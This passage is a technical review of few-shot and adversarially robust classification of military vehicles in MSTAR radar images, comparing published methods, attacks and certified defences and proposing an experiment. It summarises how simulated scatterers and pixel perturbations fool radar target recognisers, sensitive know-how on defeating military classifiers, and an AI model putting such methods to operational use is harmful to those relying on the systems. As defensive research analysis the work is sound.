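This protection somewhat reduces accuracy when all the images are genuine. For normally distributed values, the variance of a five-image median is about 43% larger than that of the ordinary mean, and the variance of the trimmed mean is about 14% larger. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, an attacker exploits errors in the estimated centre, so defending the support images could make attacks on the queries slightly easier. Trimming may also discard a genuine but unusual view, such as the only image of a launcher with its tube raised.

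### A certificate for corrupted support images

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* uses trimming to prove robustness. Its method, LeFCert, assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the data and model and can change up to $T$ support images or labels in any way, as long as the numbers of classes and of images per class stay the same. The attacker does not alter the query.

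LeFCert trims distances instead of feature values. It measures the distance from the query to every support image of a class, drops the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. It then calculates the highest and lowest averages the opponent could produce. It certifies the answer if the predicted class stays closest in the worst case.

A simplified version with the trucks and launchers shows the calculation. The squared distances from the query to the genuine launcher images are 0.25, 3.25, 3.25, 6.25 and 7.25. Those to the truck images are 1.25, 7.25, 10.25, 13.25 and 16.25. Dropping one value at each end gives averages of 4.25 and 10.25. With one image to corrupt, the opponent has two choices:

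- Make the nearest launcher image very distant, which raises the launcher average to 5.58. The truck average stays at 10.25.
- Make the furthest truck image very close, which lowers the truck average to 6.25. The launcher average stays at 4.25.

The prediction is "launcher" either way, so it is certified for $T = 1$. With $T = 2$, the opponent could make two launcher images extremely distant, and the proof would fail because trimming would remove only one of them.

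LeFCert also uses CLIP's text vector for each class name, which the opponent cannot change by corrupting images. It adjusts the weight on the text according to how closely the support images match it. On five-way, ten-shot CIFAR-FS, LeFCert scored 98% with clean support images, compared with 88% for FCert, an earlier certified method that uses trimming but no text. On TieredImageNet with three corrupted images, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 92% and FCert's was 70%. These figures are far above IBP's 23.25%, but they apply to a different opponent and come from a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images.

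As with prompt tuning, the text probably helps less for a rare launcher than for the everyday objects in CIFAR-FS.

Two variants give stronger guarantees by restricting the opponent further. LeFCert-LD assumes that each corrupted image stays within a small Euclidean distance of the original. It adds random noise to the images, removes the noise with an image-generating model, and uses the resulting features, which provably change slowly as the image changes. With seven corrupted images on TieredImageNet, it certified 48% of test images, while the comparison methods certified none. LeFCert-C relies on the opponent having to spread one corruption budget across many queries. With a budget of four on CIFAR-FS, it certified 94%, compared with 37% for FCert.

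These support-set certificates do not cover an altered query, and the IBP certificate assumes clean support images, so none of them holds against an attacker who can alter both.

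## Few-shot recognition of vehicles in radar images, without an attacker

Recent classifiers given five labelled radar images of each new vehicle score 95% to 99% when choosing among three vehicles and about 73% when choosing among ten. Almost all of this evidence comes from MSTAR. None of the four studies described here includes an attacker, and where the researchers call a classifier "robust", they mean that it copes with a new viewing angle or with little data.

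### The images in MSTAR

DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released the MSTAR dataset of radar images in the mid-1990s. Its ten classes are the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BRDM-2 reconnaissance vehicle, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. Each image shows one stationary vehicle at a resolution of 0.3 metres, so a vehicle six metres long spans about 20 resolution cells.

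The *azimuth* is the direction around the vehicle from which the radar looks, and the *depression angle* is how far below the horizontal it looks. *Few-shot SAR target classification via meta-learning with hybrid models* (2024) gives the azimuth spacing as 1° over the full circle. In the standard split, the training images are taken at a depression angle of 17° and the test images at 15°.

The standard training set has 2,747 images, or 232 to 299 per class. The size of the test set varies between papers. Ying, Ke and colleagues count 3,203 test images in *Diffusion-augmented direct classification*, while the class counts that Zhao, Xue and colleagues (2026) give in *ConFAS-Net* add up to 2,425. The extra images are all of the BMP-2 and the T-72, for which Ying and colleagues have about three times as many, possibly because they include three individual vehicles of each type instead of one.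 Each training class has fewer images than the 360 one-degree steps in a circle, so it could come from one circuit around one vehicle. If so, much of the standard test measures only whether a classifier can recognise the same vehicle from 2° lower.

### Why the image changes with the angle of view

In a radar image, a vehicle is a group of bright points, called *scattering centres*, with a dark shadow behind it. A surface looks bright only if it sends the radar's pulse back the way it came. For a flat panel of width $L$ and a radar of wavelength $\lambda$, the echo first drops to zero when the panel has turned away from the radar by an angle $\theta$ with

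$$\sin\theta = \frac{\lambda}{2L}$$

MSTAR's radar worked in the X-band, at a wavelength of about 3 cm, so a panel one metre wide goes dark in the image after the vehicle turns by about 0.9°. An inward corner, such as the one between a turret and the hull, returns the pulse over a much wider range of angles, but its bright point still moves across the image as the vehicle turns.

The depression angle $\delta$ also matters, because a vehicle of height $h$ casts a radar shadow of length $h/\tan\delta$ on flat ground. For a vehicle 2.4 metres tall, the shadow is 9.0 metres long at 15° and 4.2 metres long at 30°.

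In *Exploiting azimuthal variance of scatterers for multiple-look SAR recognition*, Bhanu and Jones (2002) report that the scattering centres of MSTAR vehicles shift so much with azimuth that a recogniser's results at different azimuths are independent, even when the angles differ only slightly. Looking at a vehicle several times therefore helps to identify it, but a support set of only five images lacks most of the vehicle's possible appearances.

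### Seven base classes and three new vehicles

In *MSMC*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use seven MSTAR classes as base classes, with 200 images each, and keep the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4 as novel classes. They chose those three because MSTAR has images of them at depression angles of 15°, 17° and 30°. Each test task is three-way, with one or five support images and 30 query images per class, and the results are averages over 1,000 tasks.

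Their extractor first looks at the whole image, then picks three smaller windows, enlarges them and extracts a second set of features from these crops. The final vector gives a weight of 70% to the whole image and 30% to the crops. The head is ProtoNet's class averages. Training minimises

$$0.8\,L_{\text{meta}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{contrast}}$$

where $L_{\text{meta}}$ is the usual loss on the query images of a practice episode. The contrastive loss $L_{\text{contrast}}$ works like R-MAML's contrastive term, but the program alters the images by flipping, rotating, blurring or adding noise, without any attacks. It also pushes apart different images of the same vehicle.

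Chen, Yang and colleagues compared this with six earlier methods. The table shows ProtoNet and the two most recent of the six, HENC and MCL-DMM. The angles are the depression angles of the support and query images. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Three-way MSTAR | 17° and 17°, one-shot | 17° and 17°, five-shot | 30° and 30°, one-shot | 30° and 30°, five-shot | 17° and 30°, one-shot | 17° and 30°, five-shot |
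|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 75.40% | 84.79% | 73.60% | 82.34% | 68.06% | 74.07% |
| HENC | 89.83% | 95.25% | 86.70% | 92.67% | 86.12% | 90.26% |
| MCL-DMM | 91.55% | 96.32% | 89.88% | 95.12% | 87.98% | 92.27% |
| MSMC | 94.27% | 97.83% | 91.47% | 96.46% | 89.44% | 94.98% |

MSMC beats the best earlier method by one to three points in every setting. It is harder to tell what produces the lead, because two of the paper's tables disagree. With support and query images at 15°, the new extractor without the contrastive loss scores 84.15% at one shot in the table that adds the parts one by one. In the table that varies the loss weights, the extractor scores 92.89% with the contrastive loss weighted at zero, although as described this is the same model. The full method scores 95.02%, so the contrastive loss adds about eleven points according to the first table and about two according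 to the second.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also chose the loss and feature weights based on how well they scored on the three novel classes. Mini-ImageNet reserves 16 classes for such tuning, but MSTAR has too few classes to set any aside. The method was therefore tuned on classes that were supposed to be new to it, although the effect is probably small, since most of the weights they tried gave similar results.

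*Few-shot SAR target classification via meta-learning with hybrid models* uses the same seven base classes and three novel ones. Its method, ADW-HM, trains two copies of a MAML-style learner, each with its own starting weights and learned step sizes, and combines their losses as

$$W L_1 + (1-W) L_2$$

where training also adjusts the weight $W$. Base training used images at 17°. In one-shot tests, ADW-HM scored 89.24% at 15°, 94.14% at 17° and 89.00% at 30°. In five-shot tests, it scored 96.70%, 96.78% and 95.04%. The baselines were MAML and two relatives of it, Meta-SGD and Reptile. ADW-HM's lead over them ranged from 0.7 to 4.5 points at one shot and from 1.7 to 3.3 points at five.

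Most of that lead seems to come from having a second copy of the learner. At one shot and 17°, a single learner scored 90.67%, two learners with a fixed weight scored 94.08%, and two with a learned weight scored 94.14%.

MSMC compares class averages while ADW-HM changes the whole network for each task, yet their scores at five shots and 17° differ by only one point. The three test vehicles are so different that the test may be too easy to separate good methods. The two tanks are both base classes, as are the two BTR carriers, so no test task requires the classifier to tell a T-62 from a T-72. There are 120 ways to choose three novel classes from MSTAR, and both papers report the same one. Averaging over 1,000 tasks reduces the effect of which images are drawn, but not the effect of which vehicles are chosen.

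### Ten classes and no base training

Zhao and colleagues use "few-shot" in another sense, without base classes. Their network, ConFAS-Net, trains from the start on 5, 10, 15 or 30 images of each of the ten vehicles and then classifies images among all ten.

ConFAS-Net pays extra attention to classes that it often gets wrong. If $S_i$ is the share of class $i$'s images that it assigns to other classes, the training loss demands an additional margin of

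$$m_i = 0.15\,S_i$$

for that class. A vehicle that the network misclassifies 20% of the time gets a margin of 0.03. Later in training, the network also rescales the scores of the classes that it confuses most.

Ying and colleagues try to make up for missing images by generating more with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, DADC, first trains the model without labels on the few available images. It then fine-tunes one copy per class on that class's five or ten images, and each copy generates 500 more. A second network learns to tell whether two generated images show the same class. It classifies a query by finding the most similar real example.

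Both teams test on MSTAR at 15° after training at 17°. Guessing would score 10%.

| Ten-way MSTAR | 5 images per class | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFAS-Net | 73.25% | 87.43% | 94.97% | 96.87% |
| TMDC, the network ConFAS-Net extends | 73.17% | 85.00% | 92.04% | 95.59% |
| ProtoNet, tested by Zhao and colleagues | 70.37% | 82.46% | 91.56% | 94.92% |
| ResNet-18, tested by Zhao and colleagues | 55.92% | 72.01% | 80.59% | 90.44% |
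| DADC | 73.31% | 85.67% | – | – |
| CFHFL, a rival listed by Ying and colleagues | 74.52% | 83.46% | – | – |
| ProtoNet, listed by Ying and colleagues | 69.42% | 78.01% | – | – |
| ResNet-18, tested by Ying and colleagues | 24.51% | 33.38% | – | – |

With five images per class, ConFAS-Net's additions gain 0.08 points over TMDC, or about two test images, in an experiment with a single random seed. The gain is 2.4 points with ten images and 2.9 with fifteen. The five-image gain may be so small because the network nearly memorises the 50 training images. Zhao and colleagues report a gap of about 30 points between training and validation accuracy at five shots. They don't say whether the confusion shares come from the training images. If so, the shares would be close to zero, and the extra margins would have almost no effect.

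DADC's generated images help a great deal. Without them, the same procedure scored 38.78% with five images per class and 66.38% with ten. But a generator trained only on front views of a launcher has no information about its rear, so the generated images probably vary the known views more than they add information about new ones.

The two ResNet-18 results at five images differ by 31 points. Ying and colleagues' test set contains 778 more images, but misclassifying all of them would have lowered Zhao and colleagues' 55.92% only to 42%. Most of the gap must therefore come from how each team trained the network or which images the team happened to draw. Different teams' versions of one adversarially trained baseline also differed by up to 25 points on photographs.

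Zhao and colleagues also tested on SAMPLE, a radar set with the same ten vehicle types. ConFAS-Net scored 92.50% with five real images per class and ResNet-18 scored 84.72%, far above their MSTAR results. The training images were drawn at random from the same pool as the test images, without the change from 17° to 15°. A random split makes it easy for a test image to have a near neighbour in the training set, which may help explain the higher scores, though the two collections may also differ in other ways.

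### How much practice seven classes can give

Ying and colleagues argue that meta-learning typically needs labelled data from many categories, whereas radar recognition usually has few categories and few images of each. Seven base classes give only 35 different three-way tasks or 21 five-way ones, while mini-ImageNet's 64 base classes give 7,624,512 five-way tasks.

*Few-shot SAR target classification via meta-learning with hybrid models* gives the 35 combinations as the reason for its seven-three split. Each combination appears about 114 times in its 4,000 training episodes, compared with about 57 times in MSMC's 2,000.

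Counting combinations exaggerates the difference, because Mini-ImageNet's millions of tasks reuse the same 64 classes. Counting pairs of classes is a fairer measure of how many distinctions the extractor has to learn. Seven classes form 21 pairs, while Mini-ImageNet's 64 form 2,016, still about a hundred times as many.

Episodes with the same vehicles can still use different images. A class with 200 images has more than 2.5 billion possible support sets of five, so training will practically never repeat an episode. When the support set shows a tank from the front and the query shows it from the side, the network has to find features that appear in both views. The varied images also help it learn to ignore speckle, the grainy noise in radar images.

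New images of the same seven vehicles can't teach the network what distinguishes an eighth. Seven class centres can be equally far apart in a space of only six dimensions, so an extractor could classify every episode perfectly using only those six dimensions. With 64 classes, equal spacing would require 63. If no base vehicle has a raised launch tube, training does nothing to preserve a feature that detects one, and more support images would not restore it.

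A contrastive loss could ease this problem because it trains the network to tell individual images apart, whatever their class. Some of the details it preserves may matter for a new vehicle. This would be a good reason to use MSMC's second loss, though the size of the benefit is uncertain because MSMC's two tables conflict.

Few-shot radar recognition can do badly on other targets, such as ships. On OpenSARShip, ADW-HM had only three base classes, so every three-way training episode used the same combination. It scored 43.20% at one shot and 50.88% at five, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The low scores can't be attributed to the small number of base classes alone, because the images have a resolution of 10 metres and the ship types may be harder to tell apart.

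The high scores on MSTAR show that practice episodes with seven base classes can work for three fairly distinct new vehicles, but not that the episodes are necessary. Neither MSMC nor ADW-HM is compared with ordinary training on all seven classes followed by the same kind of head, the comparison Dong and colleagues made on photographs. A team with seven base classes could run this experiment with little effort.

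A shortage of base classes would hurt a defended classifier more than an undefended one. A model trained with adversarial querying would have to learn attack-resistant features from MSMC's 1,400 images of seven vehicles, whereas Mini-ImageNet's base classes contain 27 times as many images.

### Five images from one pass

Suppose an aircraft flies past a launcher once and records five images. All five show the same side of the same vehicle, on the same ground, on the same day. A simple model writes the features of image $i$ as

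$$z_i = c + b + e_i$$

where $c$ is the true class centre, $b$ is an error that all images from the pass share, and $e_i$ is an error particular to one image. If $b$ has variance $\tau^2$ and $e_i$ has variance $s^2$, the average of $K$ images has an error variance of

$$\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{K} \quad \text{for one pass}, \qquad \frac{\tau^2 + s^2}{K} \quad \text{for } K \text{ separate passes.}$$

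With $\tau^2 = s^2 = 1$ and five images, the variance is 1.2 if all five come from one pass and 0.4 if each comes from a different pass. Five images from one pass therefore give the same variance as about 1.7 images from separate passes, and even a hundred from one pass would be equivalent to slightly less than two.

Bhanu and Jones's finding fits this model. A slight change in azimuth gives a new $e_i$, so neighbouring images are not copies and averaging them helps somewhat. Averaging can't remove $b$, because the far side of the vehicle is still unseen and any unusual equipment on that particular launcher appears in every image.

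Drawing support images at random from MSTAR largely hides the problem, because the images cover the full circle of azimuths. If the azimuths are evenly spread, five random views all fall within a 30° arc about once in 4,100 draws. We would expect this to happen less than once in MSMC's 1,000 test tasks, which have three support sets each. A query from a random direction is on average 30° from the nearest of five random support views, but about 76° from the nearest if the five are evenly spaced along a 30° arc.

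Random sampling also leaves out differences between days and between individual vehicles. The support and query images of an MSTAR class often show the same physical vehicle, whereas an operator wants to recognise a launcher from images of a different one.

None of the four studies restricts the azimuth of the support images, but Chen, Yang and colleagues restrict the depression angle, which gives a partial test. When the queries are at 30°, using five support images taken at 17° instead of 30° lowers ProtoNet's accuracy by 8.3 points and MSMC's by 1.5.

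In their tables, five of the seven methods gain less from additional support images when those images are at the wrong angle, as the model predicts for a shared error. For ProtoNet, going from one support image to five adds 8.7 points when support and query images are both at 30°, but only 6.0 points when the support images are at 17°. The exceptions are MSMC and TPN. TPN spreads labels between images, including the unlabelled query images, so it has some information from the correct angle.

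A change from 17° to 30° is much milder than seeing only one side of a vehicle. MSTAR's fine azimuth steps would allow a direct test of the one-sided case, with all five support images taken from one 30° arc and the queries from the rest of the circle.

### From a balanced test to the field

In all these tests, no class is more than a few times as common as another, whereas a rare vehicle is by definition far less common than other vehicles. Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, and that a classifier has MSMC's five-shot accuracy of 97.83% in a three-way test, with its errors spread evenly over the two wrong answers. It would then mislabel about 1.1% of other vehicles as launchers. Among 100,000 vehicles, it would find 98 of the 100 launchers but also raise about 1,084 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

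The user can correct for rarity by multiplying each class's probability by how common the class is, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. In the two-feature example, the head gave the launcher query at (4.5, 3) a 98% probability of being a launcher. If there are 999 trucks for every launcher, the corrected probability is 5%. The correction prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the classifier miss this launcher. Balanced accuracy doesn't show how many launchers a user would miss because of the correction.

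A recognizer must also distinguish the new vehicle from many known ones. MSMC and ADW-HM compare the three novel classes only with one another, not with the seven base classes. If the correct class outscored each other class independently with the same probability, an accuracy of 97.83% among three classes would correspond to about 81% among twenty. This is only a rough estimate, because one close lookalike can cause more errors than ten dissimilar vehicles.

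ConFAS-Net and DADC distinguish among all ten vehicles, but each vehicle has the same number of training images. In the field, a class centre for trucks might come from hundreds of images and the one for launchers from five. Ying and colleagues describe research on *class-incremental* recognition, which is closer to this situation. A model first learns the known types from plentiful images, then adds a new type from a few. It can overfit the new images and forget the types it learned earlier. Ying and colleagues don't test DADC in this setting.

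Some vehicles in the field will belong to none of the known classes, and a head that always picks the nearest class will misclassify them. In the two-feature example, suppose an unknown vehicle has features (10, 0). Its squared distance is 80 from the truck centre at (2, 4) and 20 from the launcher centre at (6, 2). The vehicle resembles neither class, but ProtoNet's probabilities depend only on the difference between the squared distances, so the head gives "launcher" a probability of almost 100%, higher than it gave the real launcher.

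Rejecting anything too far from every centre would catch this vehicle, but the limit is hard to set from only five images. The launcher's five support images lie at squared distances of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 from their centre. A limit of 2 would accept all of them and reject the unknown vehicle, but it would also reject the real launcher at (4.5, 3), whose squared distance is 3.25.

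## Attacks and defences tested on radar vehicle images

Adversarially trained classifiers keep about 75% to 90% accuracy on MSTAR under pixel attacks at 8/255 when every vehicle class has its full training set. Under attacks of the same size, R2-D2 with adversarial querying (AQ) scored 31.52% on five-shot Mini-ImageNet. The radar results are weak evidence of robustness against a real opponent, because someone disguising a vehicle can rarely edit the finished radar image.

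### Ordinary adversarial training with hundreds of images per class

Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, designed radar classifiers for hardware with little memory or power, such as small satellites. They adversarially trained three networks with ten-step PGD and tested them against 20-step PGD, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255. They took five classes from FUSAR-Ship, a set of radar images of ships.

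| Network | MSTAR, clean | MSTAR, robust | FUSAR-Ship, clean | FUSAR-Ship, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.57% | 75.71% | 54.52% | 42.36% |
| AlexNet | 92.29% | 75.42% | 44.96% | 39.04% |
| Two-Stream | 94.76% | 83.79% | 52.05% | 41.81% |

Mądry and colleagues' network scored only 45.8% on CIFAR10 under an attack with the same budget and number of steps. CIFAR10 has the same number of classes as the standard MSTAR test and far more training images, so the MSTAR test is probably easier. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) lists a single serial number for each vehicle type in this test, so the training and test images show the same ten vehicles.

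The ship results are much lower, with 500 training images in total and 4,006 test images. The small training set may be one reason, but Wickramasinghe and colleagues also mention severe class imbalance. If one ship type dominates the test set, a network that always names that type could score well above 20%, and no attack would lower its score. This may partly explain why AlexNet's score drops only six points under attack.

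Removing parts of AlexNet and storing its weights with fewer bits cut its size from 228 MB to 12.5 MB but lowered its robust accuracy on MSTAR only from 75.42% to 73.11%.

### Why a pixel budget fits radar poorly

A pixel budget describes an opponent who can edit the image after the radar has formed it, which requires access to the file or to the computer that processes it. An opponent in the field controls the vehicle and its surroundings, and can change only the echoes the radar receives.

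Image formation focuses the echo from each scattering centre into a bright spot with fainter side lobes around it. An extra reflecting object therefore changes a group of neighbouring pixels together, in a pattern that the radar determines. It can change a few pixels by far more than eight brightness levels, but it can't raise one pixel by eight levels and lower the next by eight across the whole image, as PGD does.

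Peng and colleagues simulated this kind of opponent with an attack called SMGAA. It uses a physical model of radar scattering to search for extra scatterers that would cause a misclassification, then adds their computed echoes to MSTAR images. With three extra scatterers in an 88-by-88-pixel image, more than 99% of the change's energy falls in about 96 of the 7,744 pixels. The average size of the whole change implies that those pixels typically change by about 90 brightness levels.

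| Change to an 88 by 88 image | Average change per pixel | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 8/255 | 8 levels | 2.76 |
| Three simulated scatterers | 1.4 levels | 3.58 |

The scatterers' average change to the image is about a sixth of the pixel attack's, but their Euclidean length is 30% larger. A pixel budget of 8/255 excludes them. A budget of 90/255 would allow them, but it would also allow attacks that could erase most of the image and that no reflector could produce. Robust accuracy at any single pixel budget is therefore not a substitute for measuring robustness to scatterers.

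The attack was tested only in simulation; nobody put an object on a vehicle and imaged it again. The search also tailored its scatterers to one image at a time, whereas a real opponent may not know the radar's viewing direction. SMGAA's success rates could overstate what such an opponent would achieve.

### Training against one threat and testing against the other

Peng and colleagues used three methods to train AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images. They then attacked 1,000 test images that all eight networks in the study had classified correctly before the attack. Random guessing would classify 10% of the images correctly.

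| AConvNet on MSTAR | Normal training | Trained against PGD | Trained against scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.1% | 96.5% | 97.4% |
| PGD at 4/255 | 41.9% | 86.5% | 13.4% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 39.3% | 80.8% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 19.3% | 62.5% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 10.9% | 46.3% |

Training against PGD, a pixel attack, more than doubled the network's accuracy under PGD, to 86.5%, but barely helped against scatterers. Under three scatterers, the network was only slightly better than guessing. Someone who tested it only with a pixel attack might have trusted it in the field.

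Training against scatterers greatly improved robustness to them, but it lowered accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. This may be because the network learned to rely less on isolated bright points and more on faint detail spread over the image, which a pixel attack can easily change. Peng and colleagues didn't test this. To save time, they trained against a much less thorough search than the test used, so a longer search during training might raise the 46.3%.

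The networks also differ in which attack fools them more often. When Peng and colleagues limited PGD to the same average change as three scatterers, PGD fooled the undefended AConvNet on 5.3% of images and the scatterers fooled it on 91.9%. MobileNetV2, also undefended, misclassified every image under PGD and 74.8% under the scatterers. Across all eight networks, PGD succeeded on an average of 53.8% of images and the scatterers on 87.2%.

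Scatterer attacks also work better than PGD when the attacker doesn't know the network. When Peng and colleagues computed attacks on one network and tested them on another, attacks with three scatterers succeeded 25.7% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% for the size-matched PGD attack.

### Training against both threats

In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained one network on both kinds of attack. For each training image, they made one copy with a PGD perturbation and another with three simulated scatterers on the vehicle. They generated the scatterers with OTSA, an attack that changes only the part of the image showing the target. They then trained the network with a contrastive loss that, unlike R-MAML's, uses the labels, so it draws together all the clean and attacked images of a class, not just versions of the same image. Finally, they added a linear classifier and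 trained the whole network further on clean and attacked images.

The network, ResNet50, scored 99.7% on clean MSTAR images and 89.6% under seven-step PGD at 8/255. On PGD and OTSA images together, it scored 94.4%, compared with 44.5% for the same network after normal training. The reported average over all test images is roughly what equal numbers of clean, PGD and OTSA images would give. If the numbers were equal, accuracy under OTSA alone was about 99%. That figure can't be compared directly with Peng and colleagues' 46.3%, because OTSA and SMGAA search for scatterers in different ways.

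FACTUAL's lead over other defences is less certain. The best of the others scored 80.92% under PGD, but they all used the smaller ResNet18. Ordinary adversarial training scored 60.47% on both clean and attacked images, while *ARMOR*'s networks reached 92% to 98% on clean images and 75% to 84% on attacked ones. This suggests a badly trained network or a copying error. Wang and colleagues also don't say which network they attacked to produce the test images. If it wasn't the final classifier, 89.6% is accuracy under a transfer attack, and a direct attack could lower it.

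The training set started from about 2,700 patches per class, cut at random from the original images, and adding attacked copies tripled its size. Patches from one image all show the vehicle from the same direction, so random cropping would do little for a launcher seen from only one direction. The loss may also work poorly for new vehicles, because it draws all the images of a base class together. That can erase small differences within a class, some of which might help identify a vehicle the network hasn't seen.

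### Defences that rebuild the image

*Scattering-guided class-irrelevant filtering for adversarially robust SAR automatic target recognition* (2026) introduces SGCIF-VAE, which uses a variational autoencoder to reconstruct the target before classifying it. The autoencoder compresses an image into a short, partly random code and builds a new image from that code. SGCIF-VAE uses the target's strong scattering points to extract features of its layout, on the grounds that these are more stable under attack than its visual appearance. A separate weighting step restores spatial structure. During training, one loss separates information about the vehicle's class from other information, and another helps filter out that other information.

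The paper's abstract reports over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and above 60% against stronger ones. It doesn't give the accuracy on unperturbed images, the perturbation budget or the attack used, so these figures can't be compared with *ARMOR*'s 75% to 84%. As with the blurring defence tested on photographs, a fair test would need an attack that computes its gradient through the reconstruction. The filtering may also remove features of a new vehicle that no training vehicle has.

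A second defence replaces the attacked image with generated views of the same vehicle. In *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) feed the image and its viewing angles to a generator, which produces a radar image from another angle. They repeat this for several random angles, classify each generated view and take a majority vote. They report testing on 50 images of each of ten MSTAR classes.

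| Attack | No defence | One generated view | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | 85.09% | 94.72% |
| PGD at 0.005 | 0.00% | 82.36% | 94.18% |
| Three OTSA scatterers | 30.51% | 75.27% | 85.63% |

The PGD budget of 0.005 is only about 1.3 brightness levels, a sixth of 8/255, although it reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. More importantly, the attacks targeted the classifier without the generator, and Brignac and colleagues leave attacks on the whole system to future work. An opponent who knows about the generator could look for changes that make it produce views of the wrong vehicle, so 94.18% is not yet comparable with the results of adversarial training.

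Brignac and colleagues report that their method raises accuracy on unaltered images from 90.00% to 94.72%. But when they added random noise of about half a brightness level and took a vote over the resulting predictions, accuracy was 99.45%. Noise this faint is unlikely to correct nearly all of a classifier's mistakes, so the 90.00% may come from a different set-up than the 99.45%.

The percentages also don't fit the stated 500 test images, which can only give multiples of 0.2%. The defended results fit 550 images. The undefended results under attack fit 495, which is 90% of 550, so they may leave out images that the classifier misclassified even without an attack.

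Like DADC's diffusion models, the generator has no information about the unseen sides of a rarely imaged vehicle.

### Robustness that comes from the background

A classifier can also seem robust because it identifies the ground instead of the vehicle. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) call this *negative robustness* in *SRAW-Attack*. As evidence, they present heat maps showing that the background of an image influenced a network's answer more than the target did. They also cite two earlier studies that found links between background and predicted class in radar data.

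The heat maps suggest a problem, but they don't show how much accuracy would change if the background were different, and Zhang and colleagues ran no test with the background removed. They also split MSTAR into training and test images at random, which makes the background especially useful as a clue.

Suppose that every available image of a launcher shows it on gravel, every truck is on grass, and gravel is 20 brightness levels brighter on average. A classifier could separate the two classes using only the average brightness of the ground, with its boundary halfway, 10 levels from each class. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can shift that average by at most eight levels, so it would always fail. Adding scatterers only to the vehicle would have no effect either. The classifier would score 100% on clean and attacked images, and a robustness certificate would be valid, but it would classify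 every launcher on grass as a truck.

Five images from a single pass make this failure likely because they share a background, and averaging can't remove an error common to all of them. Robust training could make it worse, since the average of a large patch of ground is hard to attack and so would look like a good feature. Varied base classes would help only if the same vehicle appeared on different ground and different vehicles appeared on the same ground.

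Two tests can check whether a classifier relies on the background. One is to blank out the vehicle and its shadow and classify what remains. Any accuracy above chance must come from the background or from traces of the vehicle outside the blanked area. The other is to paste each vehicle onto ground from another class's images and check whether the predicted class matches the vehicle or the ground. Pasting leaves unnatural edges, so a control should paste each vehicle onto different ground from its own class. Both tests can be run on MSTAR using SARBake, a public set of outlines that Peng and colleagues used to locate targets and shadows.

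### The gap between the two literatures

Several searches found no study that attacks a few-shot radar classifier or trains one with AQ. A single search of optical remote sensing, which uses photographs from aircraft and satellites, also found none, but it is more likely to have missed relevant work. *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (2025) covers the related subject of models adapted from earlier training. It cites findings that standard attacks work on both optical and radar images when the opponent knows the network's weights.

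Research on robust few-shot learning leaves out the radar. The tests by Goldblum and colleagues and those in *Improving Adversarially Robust Few Shot Image Classification With Generalizable Representations* use attacks that change pixels, and they draw the support images at random from hundreds per class.

In the radar robustness experiments, every class in the MSTAR test also appears in training, so the network never has to learn a new class from a handful of images. The few-shot radar studies don't test attacks. Multiplying a few-shot accuracy from one set of papers by a robustness ratio from the other would assume that scarce data and attacks reduce accuracy independently, which both the theory and the photograph experiments contradict.

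### An experiment that would join them

MSTAR is large enough for a first test. Researchers would hold out three vehicles as novel classes, train on the other seven, and repeat this with different groups of three. Ten groups are enough for each vehicle to be novel three times. Some groups should contain similar vehicles, such as both tanks or both BTR carriers. Researchers should choose all settings using only the base classes.

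The weak point of this design is that it has only seven base vehicles. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* calls the narrow range of target types in current data sets a critical limitation. It also describes PGM, a few-shot method that builds knowledge of scattering into its pretraining. That knowledge might partly compensate for the small number of base vehicles.

To imitate a single pass, all the support images of a vehicle would come from one 30° arc at a depression angle of 17°. Such an arc contains roughly 19 to 25 MSTAR images, enough for both five and ten shots. The query images would come from the rest of the circle at 15°. With $K$ images divided equally among $P$ passes, the earlier error model gives an error variance of

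$$\frac{\tau^2}{P} + \frac{s^2}{K}$$

With the shared variance $\tau^2$ and the single-image variance $s^2$ both set to 1 again, the model makes predictions that the experiment could test:

| Images per vehicle | Passes | Predicted error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 |

If the model is right, five more images from the same pass will help very little, while five from a second pass will help a lot. An arc understates the problem because its images all show the same vehicle on the same ground. MSTAR has several variants of a few vehicle types, so some tests could use different individual vehicles for the support and query images.

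The main comparison would be between AQ and ordinary adversarial training on all seven base classes, using the same extractor and weight averaging for both. Testing each extractor with both a ridge-regression head and a centroid head would separate the effect of the training from that of the head. The calibrated centroid would also need to be compared with a plain one, in case the novel vehicles share the same base-class neighbours. Normally trained versions of both extractors would show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

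Researchers would train each method against pixel changes, simulated scatterers, and a mixture of the two. For AQ, only the step that attacks the query images would change. They would then test each method with AutoAttack at several budgets up to 8/255 and with a scatterer attack computed on the complete, adapted classifier. They would report the score for each threat and the share of images still classified correctly under both. Based on Peng and colleagues' results, training on pixel changes alone should fail here.

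Training two methods with three kinds of attack for each of ten groups of novel vehicles would require 60 runs. R2-D2 with AQ took about 11 hours to train on Mini-ImageNet with four graphics cards. At that rate, the 60 runs would take 27 days on the same cards, or longer if the scatterer search is slow. A pilot with two groups, one of similar vehicles and one of distinct ones, would take less than a week.

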